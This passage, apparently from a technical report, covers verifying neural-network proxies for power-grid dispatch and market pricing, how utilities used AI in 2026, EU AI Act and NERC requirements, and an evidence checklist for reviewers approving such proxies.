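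A person who approves each dispatch is a weak safeguard if the screen shows only generator outputs, because nobody can work out thousands of line flows in their head. The software should show the largest violation, the certified gap and the age of the grid data next to the proposed dispatch, and withhold any dispatch that fails its check.

**Market clearing.** A market also needs prices, and these can be wrong even when the dispatch is nearly optimal. At 180 MW, the correct prices on the three-generator grid are 50 dollars per megawatt-hour for customers and 20 for the generators behind the line. The dual prediction of 50 and 28 gives those generators a price of 22, the difference between the two. This error weakens the lower bound on cost by only 2 per cent, but it raises payments to the generators by 10 per cent, or 290 dollars an hour. Limiting the optimality gap therefore does not ensure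 accurate prices, and a solver should compute the final ones.

When a network's answer goes straight to generators or a vehicle, nobody has time to review it. The system needs to check each answer against the limits that apply at that moment before acting on it, and it needs a fallback that always finishes before the deadline.

### What grid companies use in late 2026

The AI tools that utilities describe are mostly for forecasting or inspection. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists deep learning for load and weather forecasts, vegetation management, demand response and the coordination of small generators and batteries. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities currently use AI to forecast and to set maintenance priorities. Wilden also found that wider use is held back by results that are uneven or that nobody can audit.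 One expert told Utility Dive that most utilities couldn't trace what data an AI system had used or explain its actions.

A forecasting error can lead to a bad dispatch, but a solver then chooses the generator outputs and enforces the limits in its model. A network that sets dispatch takes over both of the solver's tasks. None of the utilities and vendors in these accounts confirms using a network this way.

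NextEra Energy, a large American power company, comes closest. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings of more than 20 million dollars in 2026 from dispatch optimisation. The software, Grid Composer, compares the dispatch that staff planned by hand with an AI-optimised alternative. *Resilient, Reliable, Ready* (Smith, 2026) describes what appears to be the same product, called Optos Composer, as a tool that coordinates generation, fuel, reserves and storage to support operating teams.

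Neither account identifies the program that computes the dispatch. In a December 2025 release, NextEra Energy (2025) named two Google forecasting models and security-constrained power flow modelling. This combination would fit a conventional optimiser working from better forecasts. The savings are measured against manual planning, so they are not evidence that a neural network outperforms a solver. Santee Cooper, the South Carolina utility in the same article, uses AI for forecasting.

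Hydro-Québec tested GENCO on a year of operating data from its 1,200-bus transmission grid, which is further than most research networks have gone. IBM Research nevertheless says that GENCO is not currently positioned as a replacement for the tools used in real-time operation.

Regulators are still finding out how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, along with their policies for it. This first step is an inventory rather than a technical test, although Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls it an audit. The commission's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a utility that uses a dispatch proxy would have to list it. The uses the commission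 already knows of include outage prediction and drone image analysis.

### European and North American rules

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity or in the management and operation of road traffic. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. The Act's recitals describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. A network that screens dispatches for dangerous overloads is therefore more likely to be high-risk than a proxy that only makes dispatch cheaper, which may fall outside the category.

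An amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include electricity supply and road traffic, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, such as lifts. A planner inside a car comes mainly under the EU's vehicle approval rules, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

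The duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness. Retraining can require a new assessment if it changes the system substantially in a way the original assessment did not foresee. A developer who expects to retrain after layout changes should therefore use the original documentation to describe the retraining procedure and the tests that follow it.

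In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) reliability standards apply to grid operators regardless of the software they use. Transmission operators have to assess the state of the grid, including possible contingencies, at least every 30 minutes. Standard TOP-010 also requires a procedure for judging the quality of the data and analysis behind these assessments. An operator that used a proxy for the assessments would need to explain how it detects bad answers. NERC's cyber-security standards cover systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, which would probably include a proxy that controls generators.

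### The evidence file

A reviewer who has to approve a proxy should ask for these items:

| Item | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Who or what acts on the answer, and how soon |
| Specification | Physical model, hard and soft limits, tolerance, input region, contingencies |
| Grid data | Dated layout, ratings and costs, and the person responsible for updates |
| Training record | Source of the data, training method, and exact versions of the weights and repair code |
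| Sampled tests | Number of independent cases, largest violation of each limit in physical units with its input, and how often each limit was binding |
| Layout tests | Results for removed lines, added lines and lost generators that were absent from training, next to those of a DC model |
| Proofs | Limits and region covered, lower and upper bounds, and whether the proof includes the repair step |
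| Check on each answer | The limits and tolerance it uses, and how many deliberately faulty dispatches it caught |
| Fallback | Longest running time, share of cases sent to it, and a trial with the network switched off |
| Speed | Total time with repair, checks and fallback, compared with a well-configured solver |
| Trial alongside the existing solver | Several months of live inputs, including periods of high demand, without acting on the proxy's answers |
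| Change procedure | Events that suspend the proxy, tests to repeat after retraining, and a way back to the previous version |
| Logs | Input, software version, raw and repaired answers, check results and final action for every dispatch |

The logs address the audit problem that Wilden's expert described. An auditor can use the saved input, grid data, weights and code to rerun the calculation and see whether the proxy, its data or its check was at fault. Storing one demand value per bus on a 30,000-bus grid takes only about 240 kilobytes per dispatch, or 25 gigabytes a year.
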